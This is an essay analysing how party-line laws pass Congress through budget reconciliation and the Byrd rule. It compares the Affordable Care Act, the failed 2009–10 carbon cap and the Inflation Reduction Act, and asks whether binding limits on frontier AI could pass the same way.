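# The Inflation Reduction Act as evidence that polarized issues can still win, and what it implies for limits on frontier AI

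## The claim that polarization stalls policy, and how a party-line law passes Congress

The Inflation Reduction Act, a United States law of August 2022, made the largest federal investment in clean energy in the country's history, and no Republican in Congress voted for it. People now cite it in a dispute about how to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually those trained with the most computation. Some advocates of legal limits on these models want to keep the subject from dividing Democrats and Republicans, because they expect a divided Congress to pass nothing. Others reply that Congress has passed several of its biggest recent laws with the votes of only one party.

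An issue is polarized when most elected members of one party take the opposite side from most members of the other. A party-line law is one that passes with the votes of one party and none, or almost none, from the other.

Advocates who fear polarization usually cite climate policy as a warning. They expect AI risk to go the same way, with one party adopting the issue, the other rejecting it along with the rest of its opponents' agenda, and Congress deadlocking. Some of them think this has already begun. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required, among other things, that developers of the largest models report safety test results to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By one account, Republicans had no settled view of AI safety until a Democratic administration acted on it. Others think the Republican opposition is shallow and could fade. Advocates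 who worry about polarization therefore advise endorsing a bill only if it has sponsors from both parties.

*Politics is an EA blindspot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk publish, argues that norms of nonpartisanship may do more harm than the community realizes. It argues that when people avoid politics in public, they take political questions less seriously than they should, nobody does research that requires understanding the political situation, and the community ends up with a poor model of the US government. Someone could accept all of this and still prefer bills with sponsors from both parties. Others argue more bluntly that industry will fight hard against strong limits on AI, that only a left-leaning government would impose them anyway, and that courting the right loses support on the left.

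Elected politicians make the most direct case for one party acting alone. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on December 1, 2026, a month after their party won control of both chambers. He said he would rather work with Republicans, but that if they would not cooperate, "reconciliation will be one of the ways we do it without them" (Shutt and Figueroa, 2026, *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*). He was talking about the cost of living and did not mention AI.

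Many American reforms of the 1950s to 1970s, including civil rights, bitterly divided liberals and conservatives but still drew votes from both parties, because each party then had many liberals and many conservatives. The parties have since sorted by ideology, so a reform that divides liberals and conservatives today will probably divide Democrats and Republicans too. The older bipartisan victories are therefore weak evidence that a contested AI law could win votes from both parties.

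### The stall argument

The claim that polarization stalls policy rests on three premises:

1. A bill on a polarized issue gets no votes, or almost none, from the other party.
2. Most bills need the support of 60 of the Senate's 100 members.
3. Neither party usually holds 60 seats.

If all three are true, the bill dies in the Senate even when a majority of senators favor it.

The second premise comes from the filibuster. Senate rules let a minority block most bills by refusing to end debate. Ending debate requires a vote called cloture, which normally takes 60 senators, so 41 senators can stop a bill that the other 59 support. They no longer have to stand and talk. A senator today can simply object, as Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. The Constitution does not mention the filibuster, which grew out of an 1806 change to the Senate's rules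 that removed the procedure for ending debate by a simple majority.

The third premise has held in recent memory except for some months in 2009 and early 2010, when Democrats had 60 Senate seats. In November 2026 they took nine seats from Republicans in what Mesa describes as their strongest midterm performance in decades, but they will still hold only 56 in January 2027.

The first premise is the weakest. An issue counts as polarized when *most* members of the two parties disagree, and a few dissenters may be enough to reach 60 votes. A party with 56 Senate seats needs 4 of the other side's 44 senators, about one in eleven, while a party with 51 needs 9 of 49, nearly one in five. So the stall argument holds only for issues on which the minority is almost completely united, and how united it must be depends a good deal on the size of the majority.

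A Senate majority could also abolish the 60-vote threshold on which the second premise rests. Using the "nuclear option," 51 senators can set a new precedent. Democrats did so in 2013 for most presidential nominees and Republicans in 2017 for Supreme Court nominees, but neither party has done so for ordinary legislation. Trump pressed the Republican leader, John Thune, to do it throughout 2025 and 2026, and wrote in July 2026 that Republicans could then "quickly pass everything they ever dreamed of." Thune refused, as *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster* (Cole, 2026) recounts. Schumer led an attempt to weaken the rule in 2022 but has declined to commit to a position since the November election. At least one Democrat who once wanted to scrap it, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, now defends it. The threshold still stands as of December 2026, but it will last only as long as whoever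 holds the majority chooses to keep it.

Reconciliation removes only the second premise, and only for one class of bills. It is a budget procedure that lets a bill on spending, revenue or the federal debt limit pass the Senate by simple majority. Such a bill can become law even if the minority votes as a bloc and the majority falls well short of 60 votes. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2025), which explains the procedure to hospitals, lists three recent party-line examples: the American Rescue Plan of 2021, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. Democrats passed the first two and Republicans passed the third.

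Any one of those laws refutes the claim that polarization *always* stalls policy, but together they are little evidence against the claim that it *usually* does. Testing that claim requires counting the polarized bills that failed as well as those that passed, and a list of famous laws includes only bills that passed. Advocates who want to keep AI out of party politics mostly need only the weaker claim, since a large drop in the odds of passage is reason enough to avoid polarization if they can.

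The three laws also all took the same route through Congress, so they are evidence only about bills that can take that route. For a bill that can't, the second premise applies in full, and the Inflation Reduction Act does nothing to weaken the stall argument. Most of what follows depends on which bills qualify.

### The route, step by step

Congress created reconciliation in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 and first used it in 1980. The name refers to bringing existing tax and spending laws into line with Congress's own budget goals. The account below mostly follows *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

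The House and the Senate first adopt an identical budget resolution, a plan for federal spending and revenue over several years. The resolution does not go to the president or have the force of law, as the American Hospital Association points out, so a hostile president cannot stop the process at this stage.

Reconciliation requires the resolution to contain instructions to committees. Each instruction directs a named committee to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by a stated dollar amount over a stated period, but it cannot dictate which policies the committee uses to reach that figure. If a committee receives no instruction, nothing within its jurisdiction may go into the bill. Supporters of an AI provision would therefore have to make sure, before anyone drafted the bill, that a committee with authority over the subject received an instruction.

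"Spending" also has a narrow meaning here. The Congressional Research Service notes that in current practice the instructions cover only direct spending, such as Medicare payments, which continues under existing law without a yearly vote. They exclude discretionary spending, which the Appropriations Committees set each year and which pays the running costs of most federal agencies.

The committees then write their parts and send them to the Budget Committee of their chamber, which assembles them into one bill without changing their substance. Committees often miss their deadlines without penalty. The rest is comparatively simple in the House, because a majority there can pass a bill even without this process. Recent House debates on these bills have lasted one to three hours, with few or no amendments.

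The special rules begin to matter in the Senate. Senators cannot filibuster the motion to take up the bill, and the Budget Act then limits debate to 20 hours, divided equally between the majority and minority. Reconciliation avoids the filibuster because debate ends automatically, so the majority never needs 60 votes to end it.

The law limits debate to 20 hours but does not limit the number of amendments. After that, senators can keep offering them, usually with two minutes of explanation for each, and the Senate votes on one after another, often without a break, in what senators call a vote-arama. Each amendment must be germane, meaning that it stays within the subject of the bill, and must not push the deficit above the level that the instructions allow. The minority can use the session to force uncomfortable votes, but it cannot block a final vote indefinitely. Passage takes the votes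 of 51 senators, or of 50 and the vice president.

Both chambers must then agree on one text. In 2021, 2022 and 2025 the House accepted the Senate's version unchanged. The bill then goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The argument that polarization stalls policy focuses on the Senate and leaves out the president's veto. The Congressional Research Service counts 29 reconciliation bills that Congress considered between 1980 and 2025. Of these, 24 became law, presidents vetoed four, and one failed to win a simple majority in the Senate. Two Democratic presidents issued the vetoes while Republicans controlled Congress, three by Bill Clinton and one by Barack Obama. Clinton also signed major reconciliation laws from Republican Congresses in 1996 and 1997, but he had negotiated over those, and they drew votes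 from both parties. A party-line law therefore realistically requires unified government, in which one party holds the presidency, the House and the Senate.

The United States will have divided government in 2027, with Democrats running both chambers and Trump still president. On the day of Schumer's election, Trump told reporters, "We have the power of veto," according to WPXI's *The Latest* (2026). In November he had said he expected to veto many of the Democrats' bills, at least until they started to bargain.

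The process can move fast when the votes exist. The average time from budget resolution to enactment is 148 days, with a range from 28 to 385. The American Rescue Plan took 34 days, while the Inflation Reduction Act took 357 after a long quarrel among Democrats.

### The Byrd rule

Reconciliation lets a bare majority pass legislation, which invites abuse. In its first years, committees often attached provisions that had no effect on the budget, and one early bill reduced the number of seats on the Federal Communications Commission. In October 1985, Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia complained that the bill then before the Senate contained 122 extraneous items, and that committees could now bring in any measure, however controversial, under a strict limit on debate. The Senate adopted his remedy by 96 votes to 0 and made it permanent in 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's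 *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022).

The Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision that is "extraneous" to the budget. A provision is extraneous if it fails any one of six tests, that is, if any of these statements is true of it:

1. It changes neither federal spending nor federal revenue, nor the terms on which the government spends or collects money.
2. It raises spending or cuts revenue when the committee responsible has not met its instructions.
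3. It lies outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it.
4. It does change spending or revenue, but the change is merely incidental to the rest of what the provision does.
5. It would increase the deficit in years beyond the period that the bill covers.
6. It amends Social Security, the federal program of retirement, survivors' and disability benefits.

The second, fifth and sixth tests mostly constrain tax cuts and benefit programs. Regulation runs into the first and fourth. Suppose a provision bans a pesticide and fines anyone who sells it. The fines would bring some money into the Treasury, so the provision might pass the first test. But nobody would propose the ban to collect the fines. The revenue is a by-product of the policy, which is what "merely incidental" means. The rule gives no ratio or dollar figure to separate a by-product from a genuine budget measure.

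A provision can pass the first test by changing the terms and conditions of spending, such as who qualifies for a benefit. A funding condition, which binds only those who accept a given sum of federal money, could therefore pass it, but would still have to survive the "merely incidental" test.

The presiding officer, who is the vice president or a senator in the chair, formally decides these questions, but in practice relies on the parliamentarian, the Senate's unelected adviser on its rules. *Summary of the Byrd Rule*, a short guide from the House Rules Committee, acknowledges that the definition of extraneous matter leaves a good deal to interpretation. The parliamentarian's judgment therefore carries great weight.

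Most of that judgment comes in private. Before a bill reaches the floor, the parliamentarian reviews the text with Senate staff and identifies provisions that would break the rule, a process called the Byrd bath. Sponsors can then redraft or drop those provisions. On the floor, senators can still object to anything that remains by raising a point of order. If the objection succeeds, the offending words are removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Senators have objected to whole subtitles and to single words. In 2022 they struck the climate law's short title, so "Inflation Reduction Act" is only a popular name, and the official title begins "An Act to provide for reconciliation."

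Sixty senators can vote to waive the Byrd rule and keep a provision that breaks it. Such a provision therefore faces the 60-vote threshold that reconciliation otherwise removes, and a party with 51 or 56 seats again needs votes from outside the party. Waivers seldom succeed. The Congressional Research Service found that from 1985 to August 2022, senators raised 83 points of order under the rule and won 73 of them at least in part. They offered 69 motions to waive it, and 60 failed. By far the most common objection was that a provision failed the first test because it had no effect on the budget, which was the sole basis in 40 cases. These counts cover only what reached the floor. They omit provisions that sponsors abandoned during the Byrd bath or never wrote down, and the Congressional Research Service considers that deterrent effect difficult, if not impossible, to measure.

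Successive parliamentarians have advised that an entire House bill loses its protection, and faces cloture like any other, if it contains matter over which no Senate committee that received an instruction has jurisdiction, or if it creates a new fast-track procedure. A careless AI provision could therefore, in principle, put a large tax bill at risk, which gives the majority's own leaders a motive to keep such provisions out.

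The parliamentarian only advises the presiding officer, who could rule the other way. Overturning the presiding officer's ruling on a Byrd rule objection takes 60 votes, so a majority with a cooperative presiding officer could keep a provision that the parliamentarian had advised against. This would be a smaller version of the nuclear option, and senators who have refused to abolish the filibuster openly would have the same reasons to refuse it.

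### How often a majority can use it

A single budget resolution allows up to three reconciliation bills, one each for spending, revenue and the debt limit. Congress normally combines these into one, and a bill that covers both spending and revenue uses up the allowance for each. The popular belief that a party gets one reconciliation bill a year is therefore roughly right about what Congress usually does, though the rules allow more.

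Congress can also adopt more than one budget resolution in a calendar year, because the federal fiscal year begins on October 1. In 2017 it adopted the fiscal 2017 resolution in January and the fiscal 2018 resolution in October, starting two rounds of reconciliation. It started two rounds in 2021 as well. Reconciliation instructions expire on September 30, at the end of the fiscal year they apply to.

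The Congressional Research Service's *Reconciliation 4.0* (2026) examines a section of the Budget Act that lets Congress revise a budget resolution after adopting it. The parliamentarian's office said in 2021 that a revised resolution could carry new reconciliation instructions, and that Congress might revise repeatedly. If so, there is no fixed limit on the number of reconciliation bills. Congress has never tested this, and it has never started more than two reconciliation bills in a year. Each bill takes up committee and floor time and ends in another vote-arama, so the majority's patience and unity probably limit the number of bills more than the procedure does. More attempts also would not help an AI provision that fails the Byrd rule each time.

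### What counts as a binding limit on frontier AI

Whether this route helps advocates of AI regulation depends on what they want to enact. Congress could plainly use it to fund AI safety research or tax data centers. The harder case is a binding limit, which is a legal duty that a developer cannot avoid by paying or by declining a benefit.

One example is a cap on training computation, which would forbid any training run above a stated number of arithmetic operations. Developers build a model by running an enormous number of these operations over its training data, and more operations have generally produced more capable models. A second example is approval before release, which would bar a developer from offering a new model to the public until a government body had examined and approved it. A third is a power to order a halt, which would let an official stop a training run, or withdraw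 a model already in use, if the official found it dangerous.

A high enough tax on computation might slow developers down as much as a cap would, but a company that pays the tax is allowed to keep training, and the companies at the frontier have a great deal of money. If the duty is a condition of funding, a developer can avoid it by turning down the grant. A fine leaves the duty in place, since paying it does not make the next breach lawful, but a rich company may treat a small fine as the price of breaking the rule.

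All three examples forbid or compel conduct. None of them, by itself, spends or raises federal money, so each would fail the Byrd rule's first test before the "merely incidental" test applies.

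## Health care passed and the carbon cap failed in the same Congress, 2009–10

The 111th Congress (2009–10) passed the Affordable Care Act, which extended health insurance to tens of millions of Americans. A bill to cap the country's greenhouse gas emissions died in the Senate without a floor vote. Both were among the most ambitious domestic bills in decades, and President Barack Obama had named both as top priorities. Democrats held large majorities in both chambers, and the House passed each bill by 219 votes to 212.

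Two cases can't settle much, but these include a failure, unlike a list of famous laws. They also fit the stall argument badly. Eight House Republicans voted for the carbon cap, which failed, and none voted for the final health bill, which became law.

### How Democrats got to 60 votes on health care

Democrats initially hoped to pass a health law with Republican support. In early 2009 Senate Democrats considered using reconciliation, but gave way to the objection that it would ruin any chance of a compromise with Republicans, according to Cannan's (2013) legislative history of the Act. Judd Gregg, a Republican senator who had defended the procedure in 2005, now compared it to "running over the minority, putting them in cement." House Democrats insisted on keeping reconciliation as a fallback, so that spring's budget resolution instructed two Senate committees and three House committees to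 reduce the deficit by $1 billion each. The sum was tiny next to the cost of the health plan, but the instructions allowed Democrats to use reconciliation for health care a year later.

Max Baucus, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, tried to write a bill that some Republicans could support. He and two other Democrats met with three Republicans, Chuck Grassley, Mike Enzi and Olympia Snowe, 31 times between June and September 2009, for about 60 hours. They never agreed, and public support for the overhaul fell steeply over the summer as the talks continued. Baucus later said that his draft rested largely on those discussions, but Snowe was the only Republican who voted for it in committee, and by December she opposed the bill too. Republicans had some influence on the text, but none voted for it on the Senate floor.

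Baucus and the White House got more from industry. Drug makers committed $80 billion to lower the cost of medicines and of the reform, in return for a promise that the government would not negotiate drug prices or allow imports from Canada. Hospital associations agreed to $155 billion in savings. Insurers offered to stop charging sick people higher premiums if the law required everyone to carry insurance.

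On the Senate floor, Republicans were united against the bill. The majority leader, Harry Reid, had 58 Democrats and two independents who sided with them, exactly the 60 votes that cloture requires. Any one of them could block the bill, and several used that power. Joe Lieberman and Ben Nelson opposed the public option, a government-run plan that would have competed with private insurers, and Reid dropped it. Lieberman also opposed letting people aged 55 to 64 buy into Medicare, and Reid dropped that too. Nelson won tighter rules on abortion coverage and extra federal health money for Nebraska, which critics called the "Cornhusker Kickback." The Senate passed the bill by 60 votes to 39 on December 24, 2009.

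Less than four weeks later, Massachusetts voters elected a Republican, Scott Brown, to the late Ted Kennedy's Senate seat. That left the Democrats with 59 votes, one short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. The House had passed a different health bill in November, and any bill that merged the two would have had to get past another filibuster in the Senate.

The Senate's own bill was the exception, because the Senate had already passed it. If the House passed the same text, it could go straight to Obama. House Democrats disliked several parts of it, so party leaders planned for the House to pass it unchanged and for both chambers then to amend it with a second bill, passed through reconciliation. The parliamentarian advised that the Senate could not take up the second bill until Obama had signed the first, so House Democrats had to vote for the Senate bill as it was and trust the Senate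 to fix it afterwards.

On March 21, 2010, the House passed the Senate's health care bill by 219 to 212 and a second bill amending it by 220 to 211. No Republican voted for either, according to *Passage of the March 2010 Health Care Reform Laws*. Obama signed the first bill two days later. In the Senate, Republicans forced votes on 34 amendments to the second bill, and Democrats defeated them all because any change would send the bill back to the House. It had to go back anyway, because Republicans used the Byrd rule to remove two minor items on student grants. The Senate passed the revised bill by 56 to 43 on March 25, with three Democrats against, and the House cleared it that night by 220 to 207. Epstein (2010), reporting on the vote for Congressional Quarterly, counted 32 Democrats voting no.

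### Which parts needed the 60 votes

People often describe the Affordable Care Act as a law that passed by reconciliation. Most of it did not.

| Subject | Main Act (60 votes in the Senate) | Reconciliation bill (56 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance rules | Insurers must accept sick applicants and may not charge them more | Some of the Act's rules extended to plans that already existed |
| Individual mandate | A duty to have insurance, and a payment for going without | Flat payment cut from $750 to $695 |
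| Help with premiums | Tax credits for people who buy insurance on regulated exchanges | Larger tax credits |
| Medicaid, the health program for the poor | Coverage for more low-income adults | A new schedule for the federal share of the cost |
| Taxes | A tax on expensive employer health plans | A delay of that tax to 2018, and a new Medicare tax on investment income |
| Student loans | Nothing | An end to federal subsidies for private lenders |

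The insurance rules are the part of the health care law that most resembles a limit on an industry. They require an insurer to sell to a cancer patient at the same price as to anyone else, which does not directly raise or spend federal money. The rules do affect the budget indirectly, because premiums affect the cost of the tax credits, but the Byrd rule excludes provisions whose budget effect is merely incidental. Democrats therefore had to pass these rules while they had 60 votes, and almost certainly could not have done so after January 2010.

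The reconciliation bill also contained some regulation, which stayed in the law. It banned lifetime limits on benefits, and the cancellation of policies when people fall ill, in plans that already existed when the Act passed. The main Act had just created these rules for other plans, and the reconciliation bill extended them. Reconciliation can apparently pass a modest adjustment to an existing system of rules, but this is weak evidence that the system itself could have passed that way.

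The Act is therefore a weaker precedent for reconciliation than people often assume. It does show that a polarized issue can win, since Republicans opposed it as a bloc and lost. But its regulatory core passed because one party briefly had 60 Senate seats. A party with a simple majority and a president willing to sign could pass most of the items in the table's right-hand column, but not the insurance rules on the left.

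### The mandate, a duty with a price

The individual mandate comes closest of any part of the Act to showing how a reconciliation bill might handle a legal duty. Congress added it because the Act made insurers accept anyone at the standard price, which would let healthy people wait until they were ill to buy coverage. The people who stayed insured would then be sicker on average, so premiums would rise and more healthy people would leave. To prevent this, the Act required most people to have coverage and charged those who went without. By 2016 the charge was the larger of $695 per adult or 2.5 percent of household income, up to a ceiling, and the Internal Revenue Service collected it with income tax.

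Twenty-six states and a business association sued, arguing that Congress has no power to make people buy a product. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), five Supreme Court justices agreed that the power to regulate interstate commerce does not allow this. Chief Justice John Roberts nonetheless joined the Court's four liberals to uphold the mandate as a tax. He noted that the payment varied with income, went to the Treasury through the ordinary tax return and was usually much less than the price of insurance. The law also imposed no other legal consequence for going uninsured, so a person who paid instead of buying insurance broke no law.

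The Court upheld the mandate because people could avoid it by paying, so it was not a binding limit. A cap on training computation designed the same way would let a developer legally exceed it by paying.

Republicans won unified government in 2016 after promising for years to repeal the Act, and they tried to do it by reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate and can't be filibustered. The House passed a repeal bill in May 2017 by 217 to 213. Senate Republicans could not agree on a broad version, so their leaders fell back on a "skinny repeal" that would mainly have removed the penalties that enforced the individual and employer mandates. Republicans held 52 seats, but the bill failed on July 28 by 49 votes to 51 because Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain joined every Democrat in voting against it. If one of the three had voted for it, Vice President Mike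 Pence would have broken the tie in its favor.

In December 2017 Republicans passed a large tax cut by reconciliation and included a clause that reduced the penalty for not having health insurance to zero from 2019. The mandate to have insurance is still federal law.

They wrote it this way because of the Byrd rule. In 2015 Republicans had drafted a reconciliation bill that repealed the mandate outright, and the parliamentarian advised that this would break the rule. Republicans then rewrote the bill to keep the mandate and set the payment to zero, and that version passed both chambers before Obama vetoed it. The payment is federal revenue, so Congress can change its amount in a budget bill. The requirement to have insurance raises no revenue on its own, so deleting it counts as a policy change.

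The 2017 clause also had a large budget effect. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected that ending the mandate would reduce deficits by about $338 billion over ten years, because fewer people would enroll in subsidized coverage. It expected very similar results if Congress kept the mandate but removed the penalty, because few people would buy insurance just to comply with the law.

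A party-line majority that cannot repeal a regulation through reconciliation may still be able to disable it if the regulation depends on a payment. Creating a regulation through reconciliation is harder. In 2010 Congress could use reconciliation to adjust the payment that enforced the health insurance mandate because 60 senators had already voted for the mandate itself.

### How the carbon cap would have worked

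The climate bill was the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman–Markey after its sponsors, House Democrats Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. It would have set up a cap-and-trade system, with the government issuing a limited number of permits, called allowances, each year. Power plants, refineries and other large sources would have had to hand in one allowance for every ton of carbon dioxide they emitted, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. The number of allowances would have fallen to 17 percent below 2005 emissions in 2020 and 83 percent below in 2050.

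Companies could have traded allowances. Suppose one plant can cut a ton of emissions for $10, another can do it only for $50, and an allowance costs $30. The first plant cuts an extra ton and sells its spare allowance, making $20. The second buys that allowance instead of cutting a ton and saves $20. Total emissions are the same as if each had cut its own ton, but the reduction happens where it is cheapest.

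A company could therefore emit more only by buying the right from someone who emitted less. The cap was binding on the covered industries as a group, though not on any one company. The bill loosened the cap somewhat by accepting offsets, which are credits for reductions made outside the capped industries.

Cap and trade began as a bipartisan idea. President George H. W. Bush's administration backed a similar system for the pollution that causes acid rain, and Congress adopted it in 1990. Emissions fell much further than first projected, and at a lower cost. Advocates hoped to repeat this success with carbon. In January 2009, the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large companies and five environmental organizations, published a detailed blueprint for a carbon cap. Its members assumed that the companies had enough influence with Republicans to win some of their votes. *Naming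 the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) recounts that the coalition needed those votes because everyone involved knew that a group of Democrats from coal and oil states would vote no.

The plan narrowly succeeded in the House on June 26, 2009. Forty-four Democrats voted against the bill, and it passed only because eight Republicans voted for it.

A carbon cap was always going to be harder to pass in the Senate, where one had won 43 votes in 2003, with six Republicans in favor and ten Democrats against. A 2008 version had drawn 48, still 12 short of cloture. Through late 2009 and early 2010, small groups of senators drafted one compromise after another. The explosion of a BP oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 made it harder to offer oil-state senators more drilling in exchange for their votes. By then no Republican senator would support any version. In July Reid gave up because no version would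 come close to 60 votes.

### Rival explanations for the cap's failure

Most bills fail, so a failure needs less explaining than a success. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) uses this point to caution against reading too much into the cap's defeat. The history of health reform supports this, since Bill Clinton's health plan failed in 1994, when Democrats also held the presidency and both chambers. Still, advocates and scholars have proposed specific causes for the cap's defeat in 2010. The health bill offers a rough check on each, because a cause that was equally present for both bills cannot by itself explain why only the cap failed.

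Many environmental leaders blamed the cap's failure on the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard who compared the two campaigns, replies that the health bill passed in the same slump and that the House passed the cap in the middle of it. This is good evidence that the recession did not make big reforms impossible, but it does not show that the recession hurt both bills equally. A cap works by making fossil energy more expensive, and opponents told families to expect up to $3,100 a year in extra energy costs. The health bill offered subsidized insurance to people who feared losing their coverage along with their jobs. The recession probably made the cap harder to sell and may have helped the health bill.

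Other climate advocates blamed Obama for failing to lead. Skocpol heard the same complaint, in almost the same words, from health reformers, whose bill passed. The White House treated the two bills much alike. It stayed out of the bargaining until the votes were close, then helped round up the last few. It did this for the cap months before it did so for health care, and an aide to Markey said the House climate bill would not have passed without that help. When climate advocates asked for more, Obama's chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them "to get me some Republicans." Time magazine endorsed Skocpol's view that stronger presidential leadership would not have rescued the climate bill.

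The order of the agenda deserves a little more weight than Skocpol gives it. She is right that health care did not crowd out the cap in the House, which passed the cap more than four months before its first health bill. But in the Senate, health care took up most of the short period when Democrats had 60 seats, and by the spring of 2010 they had 59. Several Democratic senators opposed the cap, however, so taking it up first, while the party had 60 seats, would have helped only if those senators were open to persuasion.

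Skocpol herself stresses organization. Health reformers had Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community groups that spent $47 million over two years and lobbied members of Congress in their home districts. Climate advocates had far more money but spent most of it on negotiations in Washington and television advertising. After Brown's election, the health coalition kept pressing Democrats to finish the bill even though its main demand, the public option, was gone. No comparable network pressed them to pass the carbon cap.

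This probably helped the health bill, although the Senate insiders whom Skocpol and a colleague interviewed dismissed the coalition's efforts. It is less clear that a similar network would have saved the cap. When Brown won, the health bill had already passed the Senate with 60 votes, and the remaining steps needed only simple majorities, which Democrats could provide on their own. The cap still needed 60 votes, so a climate network would have had to win over coal-state Democrats and at least one Republican, at a time when Republicans who compromised were losing primaries.

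Advocates of a carbon tax blame the design of the cap-and-trade bill. The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and Trade Post Mortems Overlook Fatal Flaw of Hide the Price* (2013) argues that the bill's sponsors erred by hiding the price of carbon inside a complicated market. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Skocpol partly agrees, and prefers a version that would return most of the money to households, because citizens could understand and trust it. But the health bill passed even though it was also complicated and the public grew wary of it. Senators also had a proposal to tax carbon and pay the proceeds back to citizens, and it made no progress.

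Both bills faced powerful opponents, including the energy companies and conservative groups that fought the cap with expensive advertising, so industry opposition alone doesn't explain the different outcomes. The health bill had more dependable corporate allies. Drug makers and hospitals could look forward to millions of newly insured customers. A company in USCAP could help write a climate bill that suited it and still belong to a trade association that lobbied against the result. The environmental groups had no such alternative, so they kept conceding more free allowances and offsets to hold the coalition together. The New Republic reports that polluters who had backed Waxman–Markey eventually withdrew their support. The Republican senators they were supposed to bring along never backed the cap.

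Skocpol traces those missing votes to a change in the Republican Party. Skepticism about climate change rose sharply among Republican voters from about 2007, which she attributes largely to Fox News and other conservative media. According to Legal Planet, the gap between Democrats and Republicans over the threat of climate change was about 25 points in 2001 and had roughly doubled by 2010. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in early 2009, backed challengers against Republicans it thought too moderate. McCain had campaigned for president on cap and trade in 2008, but he abandoned it in 2010 when he faced such a challenger in his own primary. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* agrees that the radicalization of the right was the root cause of the failure, but defends the environmental groups, arguing that hardly anyone else foresaw the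 Tea Party.

Conservative opposition cannot by itself explain why health care passed and the carbon cap failed. The Tea Party protested against both bills, and Republican senators opposed both as a bloc. That opposition defeated the cap because Democrats were split, so the cap needed Republican votes.

Democrats split over the cap along regional lines. Those from states that produced coal or oil, or got most of their electricity from coal, had reason to oppose any cap. The health bill divided Democrats too, and 34 of them voted against it in the House in March 2010. But Reid could satisfy a reluctant senator by dropping the public option or adding money for a state, and most of the bill survived. A coal-state senator objected to the cap itself. Free allowances could reduce the cost to coal plants, but any cap strict enough to matter would eventually have made coal power more expensive. Grist's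 *Beyond baby steps* argues, against Skocpol's comparison, that a partial health care bill was worth having, whereas a small carbon price after so long a delay would do much less for the climate. The cap's sponsors therefore had less room to compromise. The combination of a divided majority and a bill that was hard to weaken without defeating its purpose seems to distinguish the two cases better than any of the other explanations, though this is a judgment based on only two cases.

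The cap also could not use reconciliation, the fallback that rescued the health bill. The 2009 budget resolution gave reconciliation instructions to the Senate's finance and health committees, but not to its environment committee, which handled the climate bill. The omission was deliberate. In April 2009, before anyone had written the bill, the Senate had voted 67 to 31 against using reconciliation for cap and trade. Republicans then had 41 seats, so at least 26 of those 67 votes came from the Democratic side. At least part of a bill that required the sale of allowances might have survived the Byrd rule, because the sales would have raised a great deal of revenue, which Obama's first budget counted on.

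## How the Inflation Reduction Act passed without a Republican vote

Democrats regained control of the presidency, the House and the Senate in January 2021. They had 50 Senate seats, nine fewer than when the carbon cap failed, and Vice President Kamala Harris could break ties. Jon Ossoff won the 50th seat in a Georgia runoff by about 55,000 votes out of 4.5 million. With so few seats, Democrats could pass a climate law over united Republican opposition only through reconciliation, and only if all 50 of their senators voted for it. Each Democratic senator therefore had a veto, as each had over the health bill in late 2009.

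### The first attempt, 2021

The Senate adopted the necessary budget resolution by 50 votes to 49 on August 11, 2021, after 15 hours of voting. The resolution cleared the way for a $3.5 trillion bill, according to EY's *Senate passes budget resolution, clearing way for $3.5T reconciliation bill* (2021). In the House, a group of moderate Democrats threatened to withhold their votes until the chamber passed a separate, bipartisan infrastructure bill. Party leaders avoided a direct vote on the resolution. On August 24 the House voted 220 to 212 for a procedural rule that declared the resolution adopted, as the Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 14* explains.

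The resulting bill, the Build Back Better Act, combined clean energy subsidies with money for child care, preschool, home care and paid family leave. Joe Manchin of West Virginia thought it far too large. He represented a coal state that Trump had carried by 39 points in 2020, and he chaired the Senate's energy committee. In July 2021 he had given Schumer a one-page list of conditions, including a $1.5 trillion limit. Schumer signed it, though his office later said he had only acknowledged Manchin's position. On November 19, the House passed a version costing about $2.2 trillion, 220 to 213. One Democrat and every Republican voted against it.

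A month later Manchin went on Fox News and ended the negotiation. He said he could not vote for the bill if he couldn't "go home and explain it to the people of West Virginia" (Michigan Public's *Joe Manchin says he won't support President Biden's Build Back Better plan*, 2021). He cited inflation as a reason (DW's *'Build Back Better'*, 2021). All 50 Republican senators already opposed the bill, so it could not pass without his vote.

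### The agreement of July 2022

In 2022 Manchin and Schumer began discussing a smaller bill that would raise about $1 trillion and use half of it to reduce the deficit. On July 14 Manchin backed out of most of that too. He said he wouldn't support new climate spending or tax increases while inflation was so high, though he might reconsider in a few months. President Biden gave up on the climate provisions and urged the Senate to pass a short bill on drug prices and health insurance subsidies.

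Four days later Manchin and Schumer started talking again, and almost nobody in Washington knew. On July 27 they announced an agreement that included both the climate spending and the taxes.

Chuck Schumer and Joe Manchin announced their deal on the Inflation Reduction Act hours after the Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act, a bipartisan bill to subsidize semiconductor factories. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader, had threatened to block the CHIPS bill as long as Democrats pursued reconciliation, but the threat lapsed once Manchin seemed to have killed the climate package.

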